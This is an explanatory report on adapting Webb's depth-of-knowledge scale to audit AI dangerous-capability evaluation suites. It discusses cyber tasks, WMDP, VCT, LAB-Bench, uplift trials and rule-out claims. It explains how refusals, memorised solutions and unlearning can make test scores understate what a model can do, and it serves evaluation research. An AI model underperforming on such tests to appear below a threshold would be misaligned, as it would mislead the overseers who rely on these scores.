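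- level 1, recall: remembering a fact or carrying out a simple procedure, such as measuring a length;
- level 2, skill or concept: making some decisions about how to approach a problem, such as choosing a procedure that fits given criteria;
- level 3, strategic thinking: reasoning and planning with evidence, such as developing a scientific model of a complex situation;
- level 4, extended thinking: complex work with many connections, such as taking an investigation from the first question through an experiment to the conclusions.

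Webb places an item at level 1 if the knowledge it requires automatically provides the answer, and at least at level 2 if a pupil who has that knowledge still has to work something out. Following a set procedure is level 1 however well the pupil does it. In the Web Alignment Tool, the software in which raters enter their judgments, one example of level 1 is converting decimals to scientific notation, because the method is routine, and one example of level 2 is drawing the flat pattern that folds into a cone.

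Webb distinguishes deep work, at the top of the scale, from work that merely takes a long time. A pupil who measures the temperature of a river every day for a month and graphs the results is working at level 2, because the work is repetitive. Designing a study of the river that takes several variables into account is level 4 work.

The verb in a task doesn't determine its level. Webb (2023), in *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, criticises a popular wheel-shaped chart that assigns verbs to levels and puts "identify" at level 1. Identifying the circle in a group of shapes is a level 1 task, but identifying, from several sources of data, a way to improve school attendance is not.

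### The levels in cyber and AI research

An auditor of an AI suite has to write new descriptions because Webb's are about school subjects. The ones in the table are a new proposal that nobody has tested with raters. All the samples are harmless.

| Level | What the system must do | Sample cyber task | Sample AI research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall | Give a known fact or follow complete instructions | Name the standard port for encrypted web traffic | Run a supplied script that trains a small image classifier, and report its accuracy |
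| 2. Skill or concept | Choose and apply a familiar method | Sort a server's log by account and find the one with the most unusual pattern of failed logins | Compare the classifier's accuracy with five amounts of training data, and graph the results |
| 3. Strategic thinking | Reason from evidence to a conclusion when no familiar method is enough | Work out from a network map and firewall rules why guests can reach an office printer, and justify the smallest fix | Work out from the training records why the classifier does badly on new photos, and justify the answer |
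| 4. Extended thinking | Plan a long piece of work with many connected parts, and revise the plan as results come in | Redesign the defences of a practice network within a budget, test them and improve them | Form a theory of why two equally accurate classifiers make different mistakes, then design and run experiments to test it |

Many real tasks are near a boundary between levels. Suppose a model gets the logs of 20 computers on a practice network and has to find the one that was infected first. General knowledge about infections isn't enough to answer this, so the task is at least level 2. If security software recorded the time of each infection, the model only has to collect and sort the times, and the task is level 2. If the clocks disagree and some logs are missing, several orders of events may fit the records. The model then has to weigh the evidence for each, which makes the task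 level 3. Webb separates levels 3 and 4 partly by how long a task takes, and this one isn't level 4 because the model has all the evidence from the start and a person could probably finish in one sitting.

Or suppose a model spends two days looking for the best settings for an image classifier and trains it 200 times. The task is long enough for level 4, but its rating depends on the reasoning it requires. If the instructions list all 200 combinations of settings, the task is level 2, because it is much like taking the river's temperature every day. If the model is limited to 20 training runs and has to choose each one based on the last, it must reason about why some settings work better, which is level 3. The task would reach level 4 if the model also had to explain the pattern and design experiments to check its explanation.

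In both cases the rating depends on details that a one-line summary would leave out, so raters need the full instructions and files. They also need training, since even some people who write test items misunderstand the scale, according to *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge*.

### The 50% rule

A category meets Webb's criterion if at least half of its matched tasks are at or above the level of their objectives. Webb derives this threshold from the pass mark. Suppose a category has six tasks, three of them below the level of their objectives, and a pupil needs four correct answers to pass. A pupil who passes must have solved at least one task at or above the level of its objective, because only three tasks are below it.

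In general, the smallest number of successes at level that a pass requires is:

successes at level = correct answers needed − tasks below level

If the result is negative, the number is zero. A pass mark of exactly 50% doesn't always guarantee some success at level, although Webb writes that 50% or higher is enough. If three of six tasks are below level, a pupil can reach 50% by getting only those three right. The guarantee requires either a higher pass mark or more than half of the tasks at level.

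The example suite scores as follows.

| Category | Tasks at or above level | Share | Verdict | Objectives below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 21 of 42 | 50% | Met | Vulnerability discovery (14%) |
| Staying and moving | 4 of 12 | 33% | Not met | Lateral movement (0%), privilege escalation (44%) |
| Achieving the aim | 4 of 6 | 67% | Met | Exfiltration (0%) |

"Getting in" meets the criterion exactly, but it has a serious weakness in vulnerability discovery, where only 2 of the 14 tasks are as demanding as their level 4 objective. The category passes because all four reconnaissance tasks and 15 of the 24 exploitation tasks are as demanding as their objectives. A model could solve 40 of the 42 tasks (95%) while failing both tasks that require a long search for an unknown flaw.

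The 67% for "achieving the aim" is also less impressive than it looks, because all four tasks at level are about locating data, and that objective is only at level 2.

An auditor can find these faults by applying the 50% rule to each objective as well as to each category. Webb's wording allows this, since he refers to the items "corresponding to an objective", but his reports usually give only one figure per category. For instance, *Alignment Analysis of Mathematics Learning goals and Assessments* (Webb, 2006) reports results under five broad goals, although the raters matched the items of Illinois's mathematics tests to detailed objectives.

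The justification for the 50% rule also depends on a pass mark, meaning a set number of tasks that a model must solve. A suite may not have one, since a developer such as Anthropic can rely on an overall argument instead of a fixed score. Without a pass mark, nobody can work out how many of the model's successes would have to be at level. The developer could then report the success rate on tasks at level separately from the rate on easier tasks, and readers wouldn't need the 50% rule.

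### Long tasks and their weight

In Webb's method, each item gets a single depth level, even if it matches several objectives. This makes little difference in a mathematics test with short items, but it can inflate the score of an AI suite. Suppose a simulated attack is rated level 4 as a whole and counts as a hit on both lateral movement and privilege escalation. Each hit counts as above its objective's level, even if the lateral movement only requires a password left in an open file.

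Two such attacks would add four hits to "staying and moving", all above level. The category would rise from 4 of 12 to 8 of 16 (50%) and meet the criterion. For long tasks, raters should probably give each hit its own level, based on what the task demands for that objective.

A long task may still deserve more weight than a short one. In *Findings of an Alignment Study in Delaware Student Testing Program*, Nowak (2005) weighted each item by the points a pupil could earn: one for a multiple-choice question, two for a short answer, four for an extended answer and five for a writing prompt. If the two level 4 tasks on vulnerability discovery had a weight of five and the other twelve had a weight of one, the share at level would rise from 14% to 45%, or "weakly met". That would be fair only if the developer used the same weights to score the model. Otherwise the audit would describe a more demanding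 suite than the one that produced the model's score.

### Comparing averages

The 50% rule has no upper limit, so, as Forte points out, a test could satisfy it with many items that are more demanding than the standards. The edCount studies that used domain concurrence replaced the rule with an average. An auditor first averages the levels of the objectives in a category, weighting each objective by the number of items the test's blueprint assigns to it. The auditor then compares this average, the intended depth, with the average level of the actual items.

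The table shows this method applied to the example suite. The suite has no blueprint, so the weights are the actual numbers of tasks. The calculation assumes that no task is above the level of its objective, and that every task below that level is at level 2.

| Category | Average level of objectives | Average level of tasks | Shortfall | Verdict under the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 3.24 | 2.45 | 0.79 | Met |
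| Staying and moving | 3.00 | 2.33 | 0.67 | Not met |
| Achieving the aim | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.33 | Met |

The "getting in" category has the largest average shortfall, even though it met the 50% rule. Its twelve easy tasks on vulnerability discovery are each two levels too low, which increases the average shortfall, but the 50% rule counts them the same as tasks that just miss.

But averages can also hide faults. If the developer replaced the four reconnaissance tasks with level 4 ones, the shortfall in "getting in" would drop to 0.60, even though the vulnerability discovery tasks would be as easy as before. The method also assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4, and nothing in Webb's definitions supports this. Forte gives no cut-off for an acceptable difference, so an auditor would have to choose one.

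Her worry about excessive demand applies to AI suites too. Reconnaissance is a level 2 objective. If all its tasks were at level 4, the suite would score 100% under Webb's rule, but a model that failed them all might still be capable of ordinary reconnaissance. Auditors should therefore report the share of tasks above the objective's level separately from the share at that level.

### Depth, difficulty and time

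*Module 3e Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity* (Brophy, 2018) defines an item's difficulty as the percentage of students who answer it correctly, and calls an item hard if fewer than 40% do. Depth of knowledge concerns what the item requires, regardless of who takes the test. Webb illustrates the difference with a question that asks for the 37th digit of pi without a calculator. The question is very difficult because hardly anyone knows the answer, but it is at level 1 because it requires only memory. Asking what a fossa (a catlike animal from Madagascar) eats is also at level 1, even though someone who has never had the chance to learn the answer can't give it.

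The word "depth" can cause confusion. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) measures how deep a model's knowledge goes. It starts with a common fact about a field, such as constitutional law or ancient Rome, and asks increasingly specialised follow-up questions about whatever the model mentions. The questions get harder, but each has a single verified fact as its answer, so most would probably be level 1 on Webb's scale. A model that does well has a lot of specialised knowledge but may still be poor at planning an attack.

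Because of this difference, an auditor can't infer a task's level from how often models fail it. On the live tasks in *CritBench*, for instance, GPT-5.1 failed mostly because it lacked suitable tools. Calculators have caused the same problem in school tests. In the Illinois study, raters found three items in each of grades 7 and 8 where results depended on the type of calculator a pupil had.

A tool can change the depth of a task as well as its difficulty. If a model has to find outdated software by comparing the replies of many servers, the task may be at level 2. If a scanning program prints a list of outdated servers, the model only has to run the program and copy the list, which is level 1. Raters therefore need to know which tools the model will have.

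METR's time horizons use a third measure, human completion time. It often rises with depth, since level 4 work nearly always takes a long time. But a task can also take a long time without being deep, as the river example shows. METR doesn't count a batch of separate short problems as one long task, but its rule allows a long series of simple steps that must be done in order, such as installing a complicated server from a 200-step guide. Webb classes even a multistep protocol as simple if a person only has to follow the steps. An eight-hour time horizon is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model can do eight hours of level 4 work.

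Time has two advantages over depth, however. People can measure it directly, at least in principle, although METR had to estimate it for most of its longest tasks. It also has no upper limit, whereas Webb's scale stops at level 4 and can't distinguish between tasks at that level, which range from a pupil's river study to a state's attack on a power grid. A suite's makers could record both measures, because a long task at level 2 and a long task at level 4 are evidence of different skills.

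### Benchmarks sorted by cognitive level

Researchers have sorted questions for language models by level for several years, more often with Bloom's taxonomy than with Webb's scale. Bloom's taxonomy is a hierarchy of learning objectives dating from 1956. Its modern version runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. It classifies the kind of thinking a task involves, while Webb's scale rates how complex that thinking is.

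*Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on student exercises with Bloom labels, and there are now many benchmarks of this kind. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) lists some for science, clinical medicine and automated program repair, and adds one for industrial knowledge. None of these tests dangerous capabilities, though program repair is fairly close to some cyber work.

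Several papers report that benchmarks concentrate on the lower cognitive levels. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) credits Huber and Niklaus (2025) with showing that most evaluations target remembering and understanding, with little on evaluating or creating. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) and Sheppert both attribute the same result to other authors. Sheppert adds that the analysis covered 12 benchmarks and that models did worse as the level rose. All three sources may be describing a single analysis, so the finding could have less support than the number of citations suggests. The finding does fit the heavy use of exam questions in well-known benchmarks.

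Some benchmarks use Webb's levels. *EduEval* (2025), a Chinese education benchmark with 24 tasks and 11,150 questions, matches memory and understanding to levels 1 and 2, application and reasoning to level 3, and creativity to level 4. This is quicker than rating each question but can't be very exact. By Webb's definition, a creative task is at level 4 only if it also requires long and complex work, which writing a short poem might not.

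*Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) used Webb's scale more thoroughly. The researchers started with 834 human-written questions about university textbooks in mathematics and science. GPT-4 Turbo picked out the level 3 questions, and the researchers narrowed these down to 91. The model then broke each one into simpler questions that someone would need to be able to answer first, which gave 359 at level 2 and 1,121 at level 1. The researchers left out level 4 because school tests rarely include it.

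GPT-4 Turbo graded answers from eight models on a scale of 1 to 5. Seven of the eight did worst at level 3. The weakest, LLaMA 2 7B, averaged 3.83 at level 1 and 3.17 at level 3, while the strongest, LLaMA 3 70B, averaged 4.76 and 4.65. These models are now very old, but depth already made little difference to the strongest one's scores.

Models sometimes did well on a deep question and worse on the simpler ones beneath it. This happened in 23% of the comparisons for LLaMA 3 8B, while in 41% the model did worse on the deeper question. In one case, LLaMA 3 70B correctly recalled a complicated formula for a level 3 question, then failed to apply it at level 2. Ko and colleagues suggest that answers to deep questions are sometimes conceptual text that a model can memorise, whereas a calculation with new numbers is harder to memorise.

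### When a model has seen the solution

Memorisation is the biggest problem in applying Webb's scale to AI. Webb rated an item level 1 if having the knowledge it requires automatically gives the answer. A task that takes a security expert hours of reasoning may therefore be level 1 for a model whose training data included the solution.

Schools partly avoid the problem because raters have a particular kind of test-taker in mind. Nowak told them to consider what a typical pupil in the grade would know or be able to do, so the levels vary somewhat between grades. One of Webb's examples of level 4 work involves data from a complex experiment that is "novel to the student". Teachers can usually choose such an experiment because they have a fair idea of what their pupils have studied. There is no typical AI model, however, and outsiders rarely know what was in a particular model's training data.

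Ko and colleagues tried to estimate how much models relied on memory by looking at the words in each answer to which the model gave the lowest probability. If even those words had a fairly high probability, the text was more likely to have been in the model's training data. By this measure, models relied on memory most at level 1 and least at level 3. The method is indirect, though, since an answer about a common concept may get a high probability even if its exact wording was not in the training data.

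A more direct approach is to change the task. Sheppert reports on BloomAPR, which tests how well models repair faulty programs. Models succeeded 81% of the time at the "remember" level, but 43% of the time when they had to apply the same knowledge with minor variations. Evaluators might vary a cyber task in a similar way, by changing the layout of a practice network and the location of the flaw while keeping the reasoning the same. If a model's success rate drops sharply on the new version, much of its earlier success was probably recall.

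The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose that ten of the fifteen exploitation tasks at level in the example suite come from old hacking competitions with published solutions. For a model that has learned those solutions, the ten tasks are at level 1. The share at level in "getting in" then falls from 21 of 42 to 11 of 42, or 26%, and the category fails, though it still passes for a model that hasn't seen the solutions. The depth score would then depend on the model as well as the suite, and it would have to be recalculated for every new model.

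It seems better to keep the rating fixed by basing it on the demand the task would place on a reference person, such as a competent security specialist who hasn't seen it. The auditor can then record separately whether and when a solution became public. Other people can check that record, while a guess about what a model remembers is very hard to check.

How much memorisation matters depends on the objective. Attackers often use known flaws, so a model that can recall a working attack on widely used software is dangerous even if it reasons very little. For that part of exploitation, success by recall is still evidence of the capability. In vulnerability discovery, however, the objective is to find flaws that nobody has described. A model that finds a well-known flaw may only be recalling it from its training data, in which case its success is not evidence that it could find a new one.

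### What the instructions give away

Detailed instructions lower the level of a task in much the same way. If a model has to break into a practice network with no guidance, it must decide what to examine, form a theory about the weakest point and change its plan when an attempt fails. That could well be level 4. If the instructions name the vulnerable server, describe the flaw and list the commands in order, the model only has to follow the steps, and the task is at level 1 even though the network and the final result are the same. Even a list of four possible answers can lower the level, since the model may only need to recognise the right one.

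Ko and colleagues found that this kind of help can change results. When they gave models the simpler questions before the level 3 ones, the weaker models improved, while the largest ones gained little or did slightly worse. The hints presumably supplied steps that the weaker models couldn't work out on their own.

Raters should judge the exact version of the task the model receives, including hints and any help from people during the test. If a suite has guided and unguided versions of the same attack, they need separate ratings. Testing a model on both is useful because a model that succeeds only with guidance probably has the technical skills but not the planning ability. A novice using such a model would still need someone else to write the plan, whereas an expert could write it and leave the rest to the model.

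## Why do multiple-choice knowledge tests fall short of thresholds about real assistance?

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern *uplift*, meaning what people can do with an AI system that they couldn't do without it. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, depends on how much a system helps people with basic technical backgrounds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) treats uplift as doing better than one would with the internet alone. A direct test would therefore need two groups of people, one with the system and one without. Most biology benchmarks instead ask the model single questions and involve no user.

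As a harmless example, suppose a system crosses a threshold if it helps people who have never baked develop a bread recipe that works reliably at high altitude. They would have to plan a series of trial loaves, work out why each one failed and change the recipe, perhaps for weeks. That work is at level 4 (extended thinking) on Webb's depth-of-knowledge scale, while a question about which of four temperatures kills yeast is at level 1 (recall). Real uplift thresholds also describe long projects with many connected parts, so an auditor would probably put their main objectives at level 4.

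### Three knowledge tests on Webb's scale

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants wrote threat models, then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. To avoid helping attackers, the questions cover knowledge close to, or part of, the dangerous material and leave out the most sensitive details.

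Li and colleagues checked this substitution with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after training that made them forget the subject. This is some evidence that WMDP can stand in for more sensitive knowledge, though it comes from only two models. It isn't evidence that a model can use the knowledge.

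In 2024 the open model Yi-34B answered 76% of the biology questions and 46% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 86% in biology and 77% in chemistry for Llama 4 Maverick, a later open model.

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment went wrong. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, the test has 322 questions, some with images, and excludes overtly hazardous material.

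Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the correct ones, according to Zhang and colleagues. Experts averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to use anything except language models and colleagues. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports 43.8% for a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026, more than any expert who took the test, although many experts answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

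The experts' 22% score greatly understates their knowledge, because one wrong statement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, an expert who judged 81% of statements correctly would score about 22%. A model would need to judge about 92% correctly to score 54%, so the model is still clearly ahead.

LAB-Bench (2024) tests ordinary biology research with questions about scientific papers, figures, databases, DNA sequences and faulty laboratory instructions. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LABBench2* that the original used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier. They report that models have scored close to the maximum on some parts and higher than people on others, including planning DNA experiments, though they warn that the human results for that part have limitations. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working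 alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench.

The table rates the typical formats of the three tests. No panel of raters has done this, so the levels are provisional.

| Test | Typical format | Likely DOK level | Comparison | Recent model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Choose one of four answers | Mostly 1, sometimes 2 | 25% by guessing | 86% in biology, 77% in chemistry |
| VCT | Mark every correct statement about a laboratory problem | 2 or 3 | 22% for experts | About 54% |
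| LAB-Bench | Choose one answer about a figure, a sequence or a faulty procedure | 1 to 3 | Models have overtaken people on some parts | 60.5% in a study with 2025 models |

WMDP occasionally reaches level 2 because some of its cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret code or network traffic. A VCT question is at level 3 if the model has to weigh several explanations for a failed experiment, and at level 2 if a familiar check is enough.

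None of these formats reaches level 4. If raters matched the questions to level 4 objectives, depth-of-knowledge consistency would be 0% however many questions there were. The other criteria wouldn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues chose biology questions to cover each stage of a weapons project, so WMDP might well meet the range criterion, and it has more than enough questions for categorical concurrence.

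### Adding 200 questions to the example suite

The same thing happens when a developer adds recall questions to a suite that already has better tasks. In the example suite, "getting in" just meets Webb's 50% rule, with 21 of its 42 tasks at or above the level of their objectives. Suppose the developer adds 200 level 1 questions, 50 for each of the category's four objectives. All four objectives are at level 2 or higher, so every new question falls below the level of its objective.

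| Measure for "getting in" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 42 | 242 |
| Range of knowledge | 75% | 100% |
| Balance index | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Tasks at or above level | 21 of 42 (50%) | 21 of 242 (9%) |

Range and balance both improve, while depth drops from a pass to a clear fail. But the suite has lost no evidence, because all 21 demanding tasks are still there and a model's results on them mean the same as before. The developer could also raise the depth figure to 100% by deleting the 21 easier tasks, without adding any evidence.

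An auditor should therefore report the number of demanding tasks as well as their share. Here the number stays at 21, which describes what happened better than either 50% or 9%.

The low depth figure is still a useful warning if the developer reports one overall score. A model that answered all 200 questions correctly and failed all 42 original tasks would score 83% in the category, so it would look very capable without having carried out any part of an attack. Scoring the knowledge questions as a separate suite would avoid this and leave the depth figure for the original tasks at 50%.

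### What the format leaves out

A multiple-choice question already contains the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Laurent and colleagues mostly dropped this format in LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks. Models usually have to write their own answers, and often have to find the relevant information in a file or a long paper first. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task. The missing answer options can't explain the whole drop, because many of the questions are new and some are harder.

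The questions about figures and tables separate these causes better. Each comes in three versions, in which the model gets an image of the figure or table, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell from each version to the next. A model that reads a figure well may therefore be much less useful to someone who doesn't know which paper to look in.

Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of the planning. Each LAB-Bench question about DNA experiments covered a narrow part of a realistic project. LABBench2 has only 14 tasks in which the model has to design the whole procedure, including the materials and every step, and software then simulates whether the design would work. The most demanding tasks are scarce in cyber suites too.

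A troubleshooting question also starts after someone has noticed that an experiment failed and written down what happened, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not realise that anything is wrong until several steps later. Even a correct diagnosis may be hard to use. Laurent and colleagues tell models to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A novice given six suggestions would have to try them one by one or know enough to choose between them.

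Errors also matter more in a long project than in a test. A model that answers 90% of separate questions correctly has done well, but with the same accuracy at each step, it has only a 12% chance of completing a project of 20 dependent steps without a mistake. It can still succeed if it or the user notices and repairs errors, an ability that unrelated questions don't measure.

Written tests can't measure hands-on skill, because a baker can know how dough should feel and still knead it badly. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out physical laboratory work, along with projects that take days or weeks and have unclear goals.

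Multiple-choice tests also leave out the user. Zhang and colleagues studied this by giving test questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions with and without language models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer computer tasks, mostly one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models could use several leading systems from mid-2025.

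On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, above the experts' 22%. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" across all eight benchmarks, but the confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The accuracy figures they give rise from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large improvement, at about three and a half times the accuracy.

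But the novices often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 42%, while the models alone scored 60.5%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found the questions for both benchmarks online, so the exception is weak evidence that people improve on what models can do, even though Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting HLE data early.

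### When a knowledge test is still useful

Multiple-choice questions aren't always shallow. The experts who took the VCT had time to search the internet and still got most questions wrong, so most answers must have been hard to look up. Picking out the correct statements can also take a lot of reasoning. A good set of such questions might satisfy the 50% rule for a level 3 objective, such as working out why an experiment failed.

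Knowledge may also be what a user lacks. The whole bread project is at level 4, but a baker who is stuck because of one wrong temperature needs only a level 1 answer. If missing facts are the main obstacle for novices, a model that supplies them could provide real uplift without planning anything. A knowledge test would then measure the right thing, but someone would have to show that missing facts are the main obstacle.

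These tests are also quick, cheap and easy to repeat. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so the 95% margin of error for Llama 4 Maverick's score on it is less than two percentage points. A trial with human participants takes months and gives a much less precise result.

The best argument for multiple-choice knowledge tests is that a low score is informative. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, a system that doesn't know which temperatures kill yeast is unlikely to guide a beginner through weeks of baking. A low score therefore supports a claim that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't settle the question.

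A low score is evidence of missing knowledge only if the model tried to answer the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which SecureBio modelled on the VCT. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score will be very low, even though the model may know the answers and a user may find a way to get them.

Training that makes a model "forget" a subject causes a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues' method lowered Yi-34B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 76% to 31%. They could not recover the knowledge from the model's internal activity or with an automated attack, but they ran the attack on only one question each from biology and cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats lower WMDP scores after such training as only indirect evidence that the dangerous capability is gone.

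A model can also look up facts it doesn't know. If it has web access in use but not in the test, a low score may be a poor measure of the help it can give. Evaluators should therefore run the test with the tools that users will have. They should also record refusals separately from wrong answers.

Even a well-run knowledge test can't show that a model is below a threshold once the model passes it. This can happen before the test is saturated, which usually means that scores are close to the maximum. WMDP's biology questions are approaching that point, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 54% on the VCT. But that score is higher than that of every expert who took the test, so a developer can't use it to argue that the model lacks practical virology knowledge.

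Harder questions don't necessarily solve this. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and the model must write its own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. If a future model scored only 10%, that wouldn't be very reassuring about CB-1, because a person with basic training might need help with much more ordinary things. It would be more relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts. A low score is reassuring only if the questions are easy enough that any useful helper would have to know the answers, and frontier models now pass those questions.

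### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift more directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks in Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

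The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Together they modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person gives no reason to think that the models made people worse at the tasks, but it also doesn't show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

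Results for parts of the work were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling data from all five tasks, they estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest harm and a substantial benefit. They had not planned this estimate before seeing the results.

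It is unclear whether an effect of this size would reach an uplift threshold, because CB-1 requires "significant" help but gives no figure. One auditor might accept a 1.4-fold improvement, while another might require a tenfold one.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models partly for their high scores on the VCT and on two parts of LAB-Bench, but access to the models didn't greatly increase the amount of work participants completed. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices models of roughly the same generation, scores on written and computer tasks rose severalfold. The two studies had different participants and measured success differently, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. But the models still helped when novices used them in Zhang and colleagues' study, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the change from written questions to laboratory work.

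The participants' behaviour hints at why. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells might have led to better advice.

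Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests may leave out the hard parts of laboratory work, or that novices may not know how to get the best out of a model. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. But people may have used the models more because they were struggling.

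The trial also doesn't show that knowledge scores are useless for predicting uplift, because everyone in the group with models had access to strong ones, with no weak model for comparison. Novices with a low-scoring model might have done considerably worse. Testing this would require a trial in which different groups used models with different scores. It would also need more than 153 participants, because so few in this trial completed the core tasks.

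The trial also does not give an upper limit on the danger from current systems. The participants were beginners, so the results are weak evidence about what a trained team could do. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they did the tasks separately, which removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol now scores higher on the VCT than any of the human experts. No later randomised trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models, so nobody knows whether the higher scores have brought more uplift in the laboratory.

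## Do the cut-offs hold when the claim is that a system lacks a capability?

A *rule-in claim* is a claim that a system has reached a threshold, and a *rule-out claim* is a claim that it hasn't. Webb chose his acceptable levels for the school version of a rule-in claim, because a state wants to be sure that pupils who pass have met the standards. AI developers have often relied on rule-out claims. Lawrence Chan of METR thinks they implicitly use low benchmark scores to justify claims that their models are safe, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the underlying premise that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in tests.

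A rule-in claim is wrong if a system passes the tests without having the capability, and Webb's levels mainly protect against this error. A rule-out claim is wrong if the system has the capability but the tests don't reveal it, so a suite can meet all of the levels and still be poor evidence that a system lacks the capability. For example, Webb's minimum is six tasks, but a model that fails all six might still solve almost two in five similar tasks.

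### Why easy tasks become useful

Webb's depth rule favours demanding tasks, but easy tasks are more useful for showing that a system lacks a capability. As with the knowledge tests, failing an easy task suggests that a model can't do harder work that depends on it. Failing a task above the objective's level is weak evidence that the model falls short of the objective.

OpenAI makes this kind of argument in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one biology test, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than open-ended design, so it thinks a low score may indicate limited ability to design something dangerous.

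The argument works only if the hard task depends on the easy one. Even then, it is less reliable for AI models than for people, because Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes did better on a deep question than on the simpler questions it builds on.

The easy tasks also stop supporting a rule-out claim once the model solves them. In the example suite, 12 of the 14 tasks on vulnerability discovery are easier than the objective. If a model solves those 12 and fails the other two, only the two failures support the claim, and they are compatible with a success rate of up to 78% on tasks like those two.

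### Thresholds with "and" and thresholds with "or"

The range and balance that a rule-out claim needs depend on how the threshold combines its objectives. Some thresholds require a system to complete all of several *steps*, while a system can reach others by any of several *routes*.

| Threshold | Enough for a rule-in claim | Enough for a rule-out claim |
|---|---|---|
| Step A **and** step B **and** step C | Success at every step | Reliable failure at one step |
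| Route A **or** route B **or** route C | Success on one route | Reliable failure on every route |

If every step is necessary, a developer has good reason to concentrate its test tasks on the step the model is most likely to fail. This lowers the balance index but improves the evidence. If any one route is enough, the developer has to test them all, and Webb's 50% minimum for range is much too low. A suite could meet it with two of four routes untested, and the model might be excellent at either one.

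A step is necessary in this sense only if nobody else can supply it. A model that can't write a deceptive email is still useful to a criminal who can write one, or who buys stolen passwords instead. Reasoning from one missing step therefore works better for thresholds about systems that act alone than for thresholds such as CB-1, which are about help to a person.

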